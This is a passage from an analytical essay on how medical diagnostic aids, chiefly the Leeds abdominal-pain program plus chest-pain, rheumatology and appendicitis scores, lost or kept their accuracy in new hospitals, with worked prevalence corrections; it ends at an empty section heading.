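Most of the aids for chest pain had a narrower task than the programs for abdominal pain and jaundice, because they estimated the chance of one condition instead of choosing among many. Doctors wanted help because many of the people they sent to coronary care units, which are expensive intensive-care wards for heart patients, had not had a heart attack.

Pozen and colleagues developed the heart disease predictive instrument in large urban hospitals in the United States. It estimates the probability of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, from seven yes-or-no items. Four concern chest pain and the patient's history, and three come from the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Each item present multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, from about 1.5 for a previous heart attack to about 3.1 for certain abnormal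 waves on the tracing.

In *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, Green and Smith (1988) applied the instrument to past patients of a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan. Doctors there had admitted 108 people mainly for suspected ischaemia, and 24 of them turned out to have had a heart attack.

| Probability from the instrument | Patients | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
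| Below 50% | 68 | 7 (10%) |
| 50% or above | 40 | 17 (43%) |

The instrument clearly separated patients at higher and lower risk in a setting very different from the one where Pozen's team had built it. Green and Smith concluded that it reliably identified people who were unlikely to need intensive care. No patient who scored below 50% needed intensive treatment for a problem that was not apparent on admission. Two of these patients died, but both had obvious heart failure when they arrived.

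Their figures are less reassuring about using the instrument to rule out a heart attack. Seven of the 24 attacks (29%) were in the low-probability group. Two of the seven were "silent" attacks, without the usual pain, in people with diabetes. The instrument gives so much weight to chest pain that it would probably underestimate the risk in such patients anywhere, so these two errors probably do not reflect the move to Michigan. The confidence interval for the risk of an attack among patients given a probability below 50% is also wide, from about 5% to 20%.

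The study does not fully measure the instrument's accuracy, because a heart attack is only one form of acute ischaemia. Some of the 23 high-probability patients who did not have a heart attack may still have had ischaemia, so the instrument may have been right about them. Green and Smith also studied only admitted patients, so they could not count heart attacks in those sent home.

At the same hospital, Green and Smith tested a second aid, by Brush and colleagues, which uses the electrocardiogram to predict complications such as dangerous heart rhythms. Only 15 complications occurred, too few for a statistical test, and 11 of them were minor. A transfer can also fail, then, because the event an aid predicts is rare in the new hospital, where even a perfectly accurate aid could be of little use.

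Goldman's algorithm, another American aid, predicts heart attacks specifically. Qamar, McPherson and colleagues, in *The Goldman algorithm revisited* (1999), tested it at Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut on 200 consecutive patients admitted to coronary care with a suspected heart attack. It identified all 137 patients whose heart attacks were confirmed, but also predicted one in 30 of the 63 who had not had one, so its specificity in this group was only 52%.

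The low specificity is unsurprising because doctors had already selected these 200 people for seeming to have a heart attack, so those without one would have looked much like those with one. The researchers also reviewed the records of 762 people with chest pain whom doctors had admitted under other diagnoses. Of these, 27 had had heart attacks, and the algorithm identified 23. Across both groups, it identified 160 of 164 heart attacks, or 98%.

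The Bridgeport test may slightly overstate the algorithm's accuracy, because a physician gathered the findings for the 200 coronary care patients within 24 hours of admission, and some signs of a heart attack become clearer during that time. A doctor deciding in the emergency department whether to admit someone would have had less information. Even so, the algorithm missed very few heart attacks about a decade after its original validation, whereas the Leeds program missed more than a third of appendicitis cases in its later tests.

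Other heart researchers tested predicted probabilities as well as yes-or-no predictions. Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989), in *International application of a new probability algorithm*, built a statistical model from 303 patients at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. All had undergone angiography, an X-ray examination that shows narrowed arteries, so the researchers knew who had coronary disease. They then tried the model on three other groups of patients and judged its probabilities reliable and clinically useful for people with chest pain, provided that coronary disease was neither very common nor very rare among the patients.

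Cheng, Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of the Traditional Age, Sex, and Angina Typicality-Based Approach*, examined an older, simpler method that estimates the chance of coronary disease from a patient's age, sex and type of chest pain. In an international register of people who had undergone CT scans of the coronary arteries, far fewer had significant disease than the method predicted. An estimate based on easily recorded facts can therefore still be much too high when doctors apply it to a healthier group.

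*Computer probability estimates of angiographic coronary artery disease* (Detrano, Bobbio and colleagues, 1992) compared heart specialists with a computer algorithm that estimated the chance of any significant blockage and of the most dangerous patterns of disease. The algorithm did no worse than the specialists in at least one of the comparisons.

### AI/RHEUM and joint disease

AI/RHEUM was an American expert system for rheumatic diseases, which affect the joints and connective tissue. It used specialists' knowledge instead of a table of frequencies from one hospital, so it shows whether such a system could stay accurate in new hospitals. In 1988 its developers published a test on 59 patients from Japan, all with connective tissue diseases. The patients were from a distant country, but they had established disease of the kind the developers knew best.

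A much larger Dutch test, reported in *Validation of the AI/RHEUM Knowledge Base with Data from Consecutive Rheumatological Outpatients*, used 1,570 ordinary patients from one clinic. Rheumatologists followed them for 6 to 12 months and then agreed on a diagnosis for each. The researchers scored the system against these diagnoses.

The program's average sensitivity over 26 diagnoses was 67%, ranging from 29% for one disease to 100% for another. Its average specificity was 98%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy with so many diagnoses. A program that assigned each patient one of the 26 at random would correctly rule out a given disease in about 96% of the patients who didn't have it.

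AI/RHEUM attached a level of confidence to each conclusion. The rheumatologists' final diagnosis agreed with 78% of the conclusions it labelled "definite", 65% of the "probable" ones and 33% of the "possible" ones. The labels were still of some use to Dutch doctors because agreement rose with confidence, but more than a fifth of the "definite" conclusions were wrong.

The Dutch researchers reported that the system was less accurate than it had appeared in earlier studies of complex cases. They attributed much of this to patients with early complaints, who may not yet have developed the features that distinguish one rheumatic disease from another. Rheumatologists' predictions after a single examination were about as accurate as the system's. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to have had more to do with the stage of the disease than with the country.

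### Which aids kept their accuracy

| Aid | Test elsewhere | Result | Evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds program, abdominal pain | Eight British centres, including Leeds | Just over 70% right | Strong: 91.8% in the 1971 trial |
| King's program, jaundice | Four London district hospitals | 62% right | Weak: 69% in the liver unit, a gap compatible with chance |
| Copenhagen chart, jaundice | Stockholm | Judged applicable, mostly by its developers | None |
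| Heart disease predictive instrument | Rural Michigan | 17 of 24 heart attacks at a probability of 50% or above | Unclear: it still separated high from low risk |
| Goldman algorithm, heart attack | Bridgeport | 160 of 164 heart attacks found | None in sensitivity, but many false alarms in coronary care |
| Cleveland model, coronary disease | Three other groups of patients | Judged reliable where disease was moderately common | Limited to groups where disease is rare or very common |
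| AI/RHEUM, rheumatic disease | Dutch outpatients | Average sensitivity 67% | Clear: less accurate than in complex cases |

Diagnostic aids could also do worse with new patients in subjects other than abdominal pain, and AI/RHEUM's results show that this could happen to expert systems too. But no other aid discussed here has a documented fall as steep as the one Adams and colleagues found for the Leeds program. The King's program was right in only 71% of patients in its first test, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

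The heart aids have the best record, and their simpler task probably helped. They had to recognize only one condition, and they used electrocardiograms, which do not depend on the patient's description of the pain. The jaundice aids likewise used laboratory results, which the Leeds program largely lacked. AI/RHEUM's difficulties with early disease suggest that the choice of patients can matter as much as the type of evidence. The Goldman algorithm's results suggest this too, because its many false alarms in Bridgeport occurred among patients whom doctors had already selected for resembling heart attack patients.

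## How much of the fall came from an unusually high first result

Every estimate of how much accuracy the Leeds program lost starts from the 91.8% it scored in 1971. If that figure was too high, part of the later fall was only a return to the program's normal accuracy, and the move to new hospitals explains less of the loss.

Chance could account for a few percentage points of the fall, but not for a drop to 70%. With 304 patients, the 95% confidence interval around the first result of 91.8% runs from about 88% to 95%. The program also stayed accurate in that unit beyond the first year. The Leeds trial continued until August 1972, and de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the program had been right in 91.5% of 552 patients. If these include the first 304, as the dates suggest, it was right in about 226 of the 248 new ones, or 91%.

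### Tests at the developing site and elsewhere

A first result can also be too high because of where the test took place and who ran it. Liu and colleagues looked for such patterns in 30 tests of diagnostic aids for abdominal pain, eight of which were of the Leeds program. They used meta-regression, which relates each study's result to some feature of the study, and gave larger studies more weight. They measured differences with the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in one kind of study divided by that in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. They repeated the analysis for the unaided doctors in the nine studies that gave enough detail.

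| Feature of the study | Diagnostic aids (95% interval) | Unaided doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the developing site, compared with another site | 8.19 (3.09 to 21.73) | 1.13 (0.27 to 4.62) |
| Development data or a split sample, compared with another site | 1.19 (0.52 to 2.70) | 1.44 (0.48 to 4.31) |
| Developers tested their own aid | 2.97 (1.31 to 6.77) | 0.97 (0.39 to 2.40) |
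| Each later year of publication | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07) |

The review's abstract gives 14.7 as the upper limit for the first figure, which is probably an error. An interval for a ratio normally extends by the same factor in both directions, and 8.19 is about 2.65 times the lower limit of 3.09, while 21.73 is about 2.65 times 8.19.

An odds ratio 8.19 times higher is a large difference, though smaller than it sounds. An aid with 80% sensitivity and specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Multiplying that by 8.19 gives 131, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 92%. The ends of the interval give 88% and 95%.

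Liu and colleagues fitted the factors one at a time, because 30 studies are too few to support several at once. The figures in the table overlap, so multiplying them together would count the same advantage more than once. Developers ran all eight of the tests that used new patients at a developing site, and three of those, from Leeds in 1972, are the oldest studies in the review. These data therefore cannot separate the effect of the site from the effect of who ran the test, or either from the effect of the date.

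The date is the hardest of the three to interpret. A factor of 0.88 a year compounds to about a thirteenth over 20 years, but this does not mean that the Leeds program decayed at that rate, because many of the later studies tested other aids. Liu and colleagues suggest that an aid's high initial accuracy often turns out to be too optimistic once others have examined it. The same trend would appear if the oldest program in the review had been unusually accurate at first.

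The patient counts in the review allow a rough check on whether Leeds alone accounts for the better results at developing sites. Excluding the three Leeds tests leaves five tests on new patients at a developing site, with a median diagnostic odds ratio of about 84, compared with about 15 for the 12 tests at other sites. Five studies of different aids are limited evidence, but they suggest that high results at the developing site were common in this field.

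The usual advantage of a first result, a factor of 8.19, looks too small to explain the Leeds program's fall. Dividing the program's first odds ratio of 1,941 by 8.19 gives 237, while four of the five later tests had ratios of 31 or less. But the 1,941 depends on a single missed case of appendicitis, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to about 240. If the true ratio was that low, the same division would give about 29, and the usual advantage would be enough to explain the fall.

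On average, doctors at the developing sites did only slightly better than doctors elsewhere. This is some evidence against the idea that the developing sites simply had easier patients, which should have improved the doctors' results too. However, the interval is wide enough to include a fourfold advantage for doctors at the developing sites.

### Developers testing their own programs

Researchers who test their own program can unintentionally favour it when they decide which patients to include, how to handle incomplete records and how to classify doubtful final diagnoses. Liu and colleagues add that such researchers may compare the program with less experienced doctors than usual. But developers know how to use the program properly and can train the people who record the findings, so some of the 2.97 may reflect that skill rather than bias.

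The figure also depends on who counts as a developer, and the review is inconsistent about this. It lists Sutton and another researcher, Edwards, as having tested their own programs, but treats both as independent in a separate analysis. It also classes the Whipps Cross study as independent, although Wellwood had co-authored the 1986 trial with de Dombal.

The strict rules of the 1971 trial left the Leeds team little room to favour the program. The program also did badly in Akershus even though the team took part in that test, so their involvement did not guarantee a good result.

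Sutton's 1989 review accused researchers of selective reporting, poor trial design, bias, "statistical naivety" and spurious conclusions. Liu and colleagues confirmed part of this criticism. Many of the studies they read did not make clear whether the people who settled the final diagnosis knew the program's answer, and many did not report the patients' ages or sexes. They found no significant link between any of these weaknesses and a higher odds ratio, but warned that better studies might have revealed one.

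Adams and colleagues had anticipated some objections of this kind in a statistical footnote to the 1986 trial. They argued that randomizing patients made no sense because the system was meant to change the doctor. They accepted that the significance tests then needed adjusting, since patients seen by the same doctor are not independent. They also recognized that doctors may work better simply because someone is studying them, and said the staggered design in four of the hospitals corrected for this. These arguments support the finding that doctors improved but have little bearing on the program's own score.

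Hasman, writing ten years after Sutton, praised the Leeds team for evaluating their system thoroughly. This praise is compatible with Sutton's criticism, because Hasman was writing mainly about the 1971 trial and Sutton about the whole field. The 1971 trial was prospective and included nearly every eligible patient, so most of Sutton's criticisms hardly apply to it.

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, also reported a large test, covering 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. Liu and colleagues probably took their Scottish figures for appendicitis from this trial. A program called CAD-A was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A test of one related program in three hospitals can't support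 so broad a conclusion, but it does show that results far below 91.8% were not confined to the Leeds program.

### Overfitting

A program is overfitted when it reflects peculiarities of the data used to build it that don't hold for other patients. The simplest of these arise by chance. The early Leeds database held about 600 patients, and if diverticular disease was as rare among them as in the 1971 trial, about eight had it. If six of those eight happened to have a symptom that occurs in half of all patients with the disease, the program would store its frequency as 75% instead of 50%.

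Researchers detect this kind of error by trying the program on new patients, as the Leeds team did. The program could not have been fitted to the 304 patients in the 1971 trial, and any chance errors in its table would have lowered its accuracy in that trial as well as in later ones. Such errors therefore cannot explain why it did so well in Leeds and worse afterwards.

The second row of the table supports this. It covers ten studies that tested an aid either on the patients used to build it or on a held-back part of the same group. Overfitting should inflate these results the most, but their odds ratios were close to those from other hospitals. The ten studies tested different aids, some of which may have been weaker, but the result does not suggest that overfitting was the main problem in this field.

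Testing the program on new patients from the same unit shows little about how far its accuracy depends on local habits. The Leeds table reflected how the unit's doctors described pain, which patients reached the ward and how surgeons labelled the cases that remained unexplained. If the 1971 patients came through the same routes and saw doctors with the same habits, these similarities would have made the program more accurate. The measured accuracy would be right for that unit but might not hold elsewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore rank a test at a separate centre above one at the developing site.

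Local fit differs from luck or bias as an explanation because the program really was about 92% accurate in that unit. The same accuracy should not be expected under other conditions.

### The emergency department in Leeds

Those conditions could change even if the program stayed in the same hospital. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (1977), Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, including Horrocks and de Dombal, tested a Bayesian system at the General Infirmary, where the 1971 trial had taken place. Over 13 months, 1,537 people came to the emergency department with apparent acute abdominal pain. The team excluded 341, mostly because the pain had lasted more than a week or came from some other identifiable condition. Doctors recorded the remaining 1,196 cases on a structured sheet and made their own diagnoses before the computer made its own.

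The computer was right in 69.9% of patients with surgical disorders. The most comparable figure from 1971 excludes patients with non-specific pain, and among the rest the program was right in 143 of 155, or 92%. The two studies may have defined surgical disorders differently, but a few borderline categories would not explain a gap of 22 points.

The most useful evidence on the first result is a later result from the same hospital, involving some of the same researchers. Accuracy still fell by about as much as it did in the eight centres of 1986. Moving to another town does not explain this fall, and a developer's bias towards the program is a poor explanation because it should have raised both results. The high first figure seems to have been specific to one surgical unit and the way it worked, rather than typical of Leeds as a whole.

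The 1986 trial included the General Infirmary again, along with St James's, the other Leeds hospital. Adams and colleagues did not report the program's accuracy at these two hospitals separately, but it was almost certainly below 91.8%. If the Leeds hospitals supplied 44% of the scored cases, as they did of all patients in the computer period, and the program was right in 91.8% of those, it was right in only about 50% elsewhere. That is unlikely, because at Whipps Cross, the largest of the other centres, diagnosing non-specific pain every time would have been right in 69% of cases. By then, however, the program was using its international database, so its results in Leeds were no longer a test of the Leeds figures.

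### Registrars and junior doctors

Adams and colleagues attributed the drop to using junior doctors' findings instead of registrars', and cited similar results from Airedale and Bangour. They considered the 1986 figures a much more realistic guide to routine use in the health service. But Airedale and Bangour differed from the original unit in their patients as well as their doctors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seniority.

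The program received a registrar's findings in the earlier trial and a first doctor's findings in the later one. Figures from 1971 support the idea that it matters who examines the patient, and when. The diagnosis on admission was right in 44.8% of those patients, while registrars who saw the same people later were right in 77.0%. In 1986, before the computer arrived, the first doctor to see each patient was right in 45.6%.

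Rank alone does not explain why doctors were less accurate in 1986 than in 1971. The house surgeons of 1971 were juniors, like the first doctors of 1986, but they were right in 72.2% of the cases they diagnosed. The first doctors were right in about 53%, even after leaving out the 14% of patients for whom they gave no diagnosis. Before the computer arrived, the surgical teams of 1986 were right in 57.9% of cases, even after investigation and consultation, compared with 79.6% for the senior clinicians of 1971. That gap of 22 percentage points is about the same as the fall in the program's own accuracy.

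Doctors in the 1971 unit may have been unusually careful because of the trial. De Dombal and colleagues found that these doctors became markedly better at diagnosis during the trial. The rates of perforated appendices and unnecessary operations also fell, then rose back towards their earlier levels after it closed. The team thought that constant feedback and the discipline of entering data for a computer had helped. Doctors who examine patients more carefully would also give the program better findings.

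If doctors and program both did worse in 1986, the cases may have been harder or the standard for a correct diagnosis stricter. The appendicitis results from Whipps Cross fit this explanation less well. On the patients used to score the program there, doctors recognized 79% of appendicitis cases and correctly ruled it out in 92% of the others. Their diagnostic odds ratio was about 44, almost the same as the senior clinicians' 45 in Leeds, while the program's was 31, compared with 1,941 in Leeds. The doctors' figures are doubtful, because doctors in the trial's unaided arm recognized only 28% of appendicitis cases. If the 79% figure is right, the Whipps Cross patients were no harder for doctors to diagnose than those in Leeds, and the program's drop in accuracy must have come from something that affected the program more than the doctors.

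## Different patients: how common each disease was and how it appeared

Even if the Whipps Cross patients were no harder for doctors to diagnose than those in Leeds, they may have been harder for the program. Patients in a new hospital can differ from those at the developing site in two ways. The diseases may look the same but occur in different proportions, so that fewer people with abdominal pain have appendicitis, for example, which makes the program's prior probabilities wrong. Or the same disease may look different because patients arrive earlier, are younger or older, or were selected for referral by another doctor, which makes the program's finding frequencies wrong. A simple formula can correct the prior probabilities but not the finding frequencies.

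### How the proportions differed

Liu and colleagues list the causes of acute abdominal pain in three groups of hospital patients. The table compares these groups with the patients in the 1971 trial.

| Final diagnosis | Leeds trial (304) | Straight to a UK surgical ward (552) | Through a UK emergency department (991) | Worldwide (10,320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 49.0% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
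| Appendicitis | 28.0% | 26.3% | 18.9% | 28.1% |
| Cholecystitis | 8.6% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Perforated peptic ulcer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Pancreatitis | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Diverticular disease | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Anything else | 2.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 17.3% |

The worldwide figures come from the World Organisation of Gastroenterology's survey, which by 1986 had accepted cases from 26 centres in 17 countries. The program in the 1986 trial used a smaller set of cases from the same organisation.

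Patients who went straight to a surgical ward had much the same mix of diseases as those in the Leeds trial. Among those who came through an emergency department, appendicitis was about a third less common than in Leeds. The share of patients with appendicitis therefore differed more between the two routes into a British hospital than between British surgical wards and the worldwide group, although non-specific pain was much rarer in the worldwide group.

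The route to hospital matters because each doctor along it sends some patients home. Liu and colleagues say that more than 90% of cases in general practice are stomach and bowel upsets, indigestion or period pain. They estimate the risk of a serious cause at very roughly 1% in general practice and 10% in hospital.

The mix of diseases did not always differ between countries. *Presentation and diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in Finland* (Ikonen, Rokkanen and colleagues, 1983) compared 326 patients at a hospital in Tampere with patients in England and Norway and with 6,097 cases from the international survey, and found the distribution of diseases remarkably similar. De Dombal co-wrote the paper, but a count of final diagnoses is less open to a developer's bias than a test of accuracy is.

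The proportions of diseases can also change over time in a hospital that keeps the same program. In the 1950s, perforated ulcers were second only to appendicitis as a reason for surgery in British patients with acute abdominal pain, but they have since become much rarer. One study of emergency surgical admissions from 1974 to 1998 found that cases of appendicitis fell while cases of gallstones, diverticular disease and non-specific pain rose. Because of such changes, a table of disease frequencies from 1971 would slowly have gone out of date even in Leeds.

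### Correcting the probabilities

In the worked example from Leeds, two findings with likelihood ratios of 3.5 and 4 gave an 89% probability that a patient had appendicitis rather than non-specific pain. A patient with the same findings might instead come through an emergency department, where the starting odds are 187 to 532, or 0.35. If both diseases look the same as in Leeds, the likelihood ratios don't change, and the correct odds are 0.35 × 3.5 × 4, or 4.9, which is a probability of 83%. The program still prints 89% because it starts from the Leeds odds.

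| Where the patient is seen | Starting odds | Odds after both findings | Correct probability | Program prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds trial | 0.57 | 8.0 | 89% | 89% |
| UK surgical ward | 0.52 | 7.3 | 88% | 89% |
| UK emergency department | 0.35 | 4.9 | 83% | 89% |
| Worldwide survey | 0.83 | 11.6 | 92% | 89% |

These errors are small, and appendicitis remains the most likely diagnosis in every row. The error would be larger in general practice, where the same two findings would give a probability of only 12% even if appendicitis accounted for the whole 1% risk.

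A hospital that knows its own proportions can correct the printout without rebuilding the program. The printed odds are the old starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios, and the correct odds are the new starting odds multiplied by the same ratios. Dividing one by the other removes the likelihood ratios:

correct odds = printed odds × (new starting odds ÷ old starting odds)

For the emergency patient, this gives 8.0 × (0.35 ÷ 0.57), or 4.9, as before. The multiplier is about 0.62 whatever the patient's findings. It changes the leading diagnosis only when the printed probability of appendicitis is between 50% and about 62%.

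The same reasoning works for all seven categories. If the finding frequencies are the same in both hospitals, only the prior probability in each disease's score needs replacing:

new score(D) = old score(D) × new P(D) ÷ old P(D)

Dividing each new score by the sum of the new scores gives the corrected probabilities. The printed probabilities can replace the old scores, because the program produced them by dividing every old score by the same number.

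The idea was in circulation at the time. In *The Impact of Disease Prevalence on the Predictive Value of Laboratory Tests* (1979), Wiegert and Wiegert told family doctors that how common a disease is affects the usefulness of a test result more than anything else, and that this influence was also the least understood. Later evidence from sore throats supports keeping the starting probability up to date. In *Improved Diagnostic Accuracy of Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, Fine, Nizet and Mandl looked back at 82,062 visits to an American chain of retail clinics. They compared the Centor score, which uses a few signs and symptoms to estimate the chance of a streptococcal infection, with a version that also took account of recent local cases. The version with local data was more accurate.

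Neither formula can help with a disease that is missing from the program's list, because both multiply the disease's old score, which is zero.

### How much of the fall different proportions explain

The 1971 results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy the program would have lost if only the proportions of diseases had differed, and not how each disease appeared. In that case, the unchanged program would have recognized the same share of patients with each disease as it did in Leeds. Applying those shares to the emergency department patients gives an overall accuracy of 83%, or 88% if all the urinary problems count as non-specific pain, as urinary infections did in Leeds. For the worldwide group, the estimate is 78%.

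Nearly all of this loss comes from the bottom row of the first table, the diseases outside the seven that the program could diagnose. Among patients who had one of those seven, the expected accuracy is 94% in the emergency group and 95% worldwide, compared with 94% in the 1971 trial. Different proportions of the seven conditions would therefore have barely changed the program's accuracy, but more patients with other conditions, such as gynaecological disorders, could have lowered it by several percentage points.

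The estimate is approximate because the shares for the rarer diseases are based on only a few patients, and the 1986 trial used a different database. But even 83% is well above the just over 70% that Adams and colleagues reported.

Differences in how common each disease was are an even weaker explanation for the missed cases of appendicitis. Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease, so it does not fall when the disease becomes rarer, provided that the disease looks the same and the program keeps using the same figures. Yet the program missed more than a third of cases in the five later tests. At Whipps Cross, the program had probably switched to the international figures, but this should have made it more likely to diagnose appendicitis, because the starting odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were 0.83 in the worldwide survey, compared with 0.57 in Leeds.

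The proportion of patients who have appendicitis affects how often a computer diagnosis of appendicitis is correct. In Leeds, 90% of patients the program diagnosed with appendicitis had it, compared with 46% at Whipps Cross and 51% in Germany. If the program had kept its Leeds sensitivity and specificity, the figure would still have dropped to about 63% at Whipps Cross, where only 130 of 1,985 patients had appendicitis. The lower proportion therefore accounts for more than half of the fall there. In Germany, where appendicitis was more common than at Whipps Cross, the same calculation gives 83%, so most of the fall must have another cause.

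Liu and colleagues expected the accuracy of diagnostic aids to vary with how common appendicitis was among the patients. Its prevalence ranged from 6% to 88% in the studies they reviewed, but they found no link between prevalence and accuracy in their regression (relative diagnostic odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.28).

This result is good evidence that aids were not worse at distinguishing appendicitis from other conditions simply because appendicitis was rare or common. It is little evidence about the accuracy of the probabilities the aids printed, which the diagnostic odds ratio does not measure. The regression also used the share of appendicitis cases in the hospital that tested each aid, not the difference in share between that hospital and the one where the aid was developed. An aid developed where appendicitis was common should suit another hospital where it is common, but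 the regression could miss this because it used only the second hospital's share.

### When the same disease looks different

The symptoms and signs of appendicitis change as it develops. At first the only symptom is often pain that moves from around the navel to the lower right abdomen, and signs such as rebound tenderness may come later. A hospital whose patients arrive sooner will therefore record those signs in fewer of its appendicitis cases, even if its doctors examine patients the same way as doctors elsewhere.

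Age has a similar effect. Only about a third of children with appendicitis have the classic symptoms, according to Liu and colleagues. Doctors' first diagnosis was wrong in 70% to 100% of cases in children aged three or under, but in fewer than 15% of cases in teenagers. BMJ Best Practice's *Case history* says that older people with appendicitis may have only vague abdominal pain, or confusion. Many also find it hard to remember when the symptoms began, which was one of the questions on the Leeds form. Between 55% and 70% of older patients with appendicitis have a perforation, partly because of late diagnosis, so their disease is also more advanced when a surgeon sees it.

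Age also affects which illnesses are labelled non-specific pain. In *Presentation of cancer to hospital as 'acute abdominal pain'*, de Dombal, Matharu and colleagues (1980) followed 5,675 patients from five hospitals in England, Scotland and Denmark, of whom 106 turned out to have abdominal cancer. Among patients over 50 whose pain was thought to be non-specific, the risk of cancer was 10%. The findings in this category must therefore depend partly on how many older people it includes.

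This evidence shows that patients differ from one another, but it does not establish that hospitals differ in the patients they see. To show that, researchers would need the frequency of each finding in each disease at several hospitals, or at least the patients' ages, which many studies left out. The Leeds team took up the question in *Geographical Variation in Disease Presentation* (de Dombal, Staniland and Clamp, 1981).

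The correction for different proportions fails here because the likelihood ratios no longer cancel. Suppose the patients in the emergency department arrive early, so only 45% of those with appendicitis have rebound tenderness, instead of the 70% in the invented Leeds figures. Rebound tenderness still occurs in 20% of patients with non-specific pain, and the second finding still has a likelihood ratio of 4. The table shows the results for two patients who both have the second finding.

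| Probability of appendicitis | With rebound tenderness | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program prints | 89% | 46% |
| After correcting the proportions | 83% | 35% |
| Correct answer | 76% | 49% |

The correction lowers the first patient's odds of appendicitis, but not enough. It also lowers the second patient's odds, which should go up because the absence of rebound tenderness is weaker evidence against appendicitis when patients arrive early. No single multiplier can be right for both, so the hospital would have to count again how often each finding occurs in its own patients.

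Selection by other doctors is harder to deal with because it changes both how common a disease is and how it appears. For example, general practitioners might send to hospital every patient with rebound tenderness but only a quarter of those without it. If the sign occurs in 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain before this selection, its likelihood ratio is 3.5. Among the patients who reach the hospital, it occurs in 90% and 50%, and the ratio is only 1.8. The odds of appendicitis also nearly double, because a larger share of the people with non-specific pain stay at home.

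For a patient with the sign, the two changes cancel exactly, because the practitioners referred every such patient. But a hospital that updated its starting odds and kept the old likelihood ratio would count the sign twice, once in the higher starting odds and again in the likelihood ratio. Its odds for that patient would be almost double the correct ones, so updating only the starting odds could be worse than leaving the program alone.

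### Appendicitis scores in other countries

Researchers have since tested simpler aids in far more places than the Leeds program reached. The best known is the Alvarado score, from the United States, which awards up to ten points for symptoms, signs and test results. Alvarado published it in 1986, basing it on hospital patients, 82% of whom had appendicitis. *The Alvarado score for predicting acute appendicitis* (Ohle, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 42 studies from countries including Pakistan, Argentina and Sweden. The share of patients with appendicitis in those studies ranged from 32% to 92%.

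Reviewers compared the number of appendicitis cases predicted from Alvarado's original results with the number that occurred. In the six studies where appendicitis was more common than among Alvarado's own patients, the predictions were close for medium and high scores. In the 24 studies where it was less common, the score predicted too many cases at every level. The correction formula implies that a score with a fixed starting probability will make this error. But results varied so widely across those 24 studies that the reviewers suspected age and sex also played a part.

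The difference between men and women was striking. A ratio of 1 in the table means the predicted and actual numbers agreed.

| Alvarado score | Predicted ÷ actual cases, men | Predicted ÷ actual cases, women |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 1.06 | 5.35 |
| Intermediate (5–6) | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| High (7–10) | 1.02 | 1.14 |

The women's figures have the pattern that a rarer disease would produce. If the true odds are a third of the predicted odds, a prediction of 10% should be 3.6%, so it is nearly three times too high, while a prediction of 95% should be 86%, a much smaller relative error. But women can also have conditions that men cannot, such as ectopic pregnancy and pelvic infections, and some of these resemble appendicitis. The score groups them all under "not appendicitis", so Szolovits's warning about mixed categories applies, and a new starting probability might not be enough to fix the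 score for women.

Researchers have sometimes concluded from poor results abroad that a score does not suit a population. *Comparison between the specificity and sensitivity of the RIPASA and Alvarado* (Tabibzadeh Dezfuli, Yazdani and colleagues, 2020) found that the Alvarado score had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 70% at a hospital in Bandar Abbas, Iran. It attributed the low sensitivity to differences between Asian and Western patients.

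The study's own figures suggest more ordinary reasons. It counted only scores above 7 as positive, a stricter rule than the usual 7 or more. Including the intermediate group (5 to 7) would have caught 71 of the 76 cases, or 93%, but also raised more false alarms. The study also calculated accuracy only for the 133 of 212 patients who had an operation. Surgeons had operated on 58 of the 61 patients with high scores but only 21 of the 89 with low ones, so the calculation left out most of the patients whom the score would have correctly cleared. If none of the 79 patients without an operation had appendicitis, the specificity was 85% and the diagnostic odds ratio was 6.8 instead of 2.8.

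Some scores have this kind of selection built into them. *Evaluation of appendicitis risk prediction models in adults with suspected appendicitis* (Bhangu, Cannata and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 scores on 5,345 patients aged 16 to 45 in 154 British hospitals. Most of the scores came from other countries, and four had been developed using only patients whose appendix had been removed. Who those patients are depends on how readily surgeons operate. In Britain, 20.0% of the appendixes removed from patients of this age were normal, compared with 6.2% in the participating Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish hospitals.

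The researchers wanted a score that could identify low-risk patients, with no more than 5% of those it classed as low risk having appendicitis. The Adult Appendicitis Score, from Finland, did best. It classed 63.1% of the patients without appendicitis as low risk, and 3.7% of all the patients it classed as low risk had the disease. For men, the best was a Swedish score, which met the limit but classed only 24.7% of those without appendicitis as low risk.

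Part of the difficulty with men may be that more of them had appendicitis. Judging by the operations, up to 50% of the men in the study had it, compared with 19% of the women. If a score had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% in both sexes, about 2% of the women it cleared would have appendicitis, well within the limit, but so would nearly 8% of the men it cleared.

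## Different words and records: how doctors described and wrote down the findings

Two hospitals could admit identical patients and still give the Leeds program different data. The program worked from a doctor's record of the patient, and doctors in another hospital might question patients, examine them or describe the findings differently. They might also settle the final diagnosis differently, and that diagnosis determined both the figures in the program's table and whether its answer counted as right.

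The program did much worse at Whipps Cross than in Leeds, but the doctors apparently did not. Differences in recording could explain this, because the program's only input was the form, while the doctors could see the patient.

### What counts as rebound tenderness

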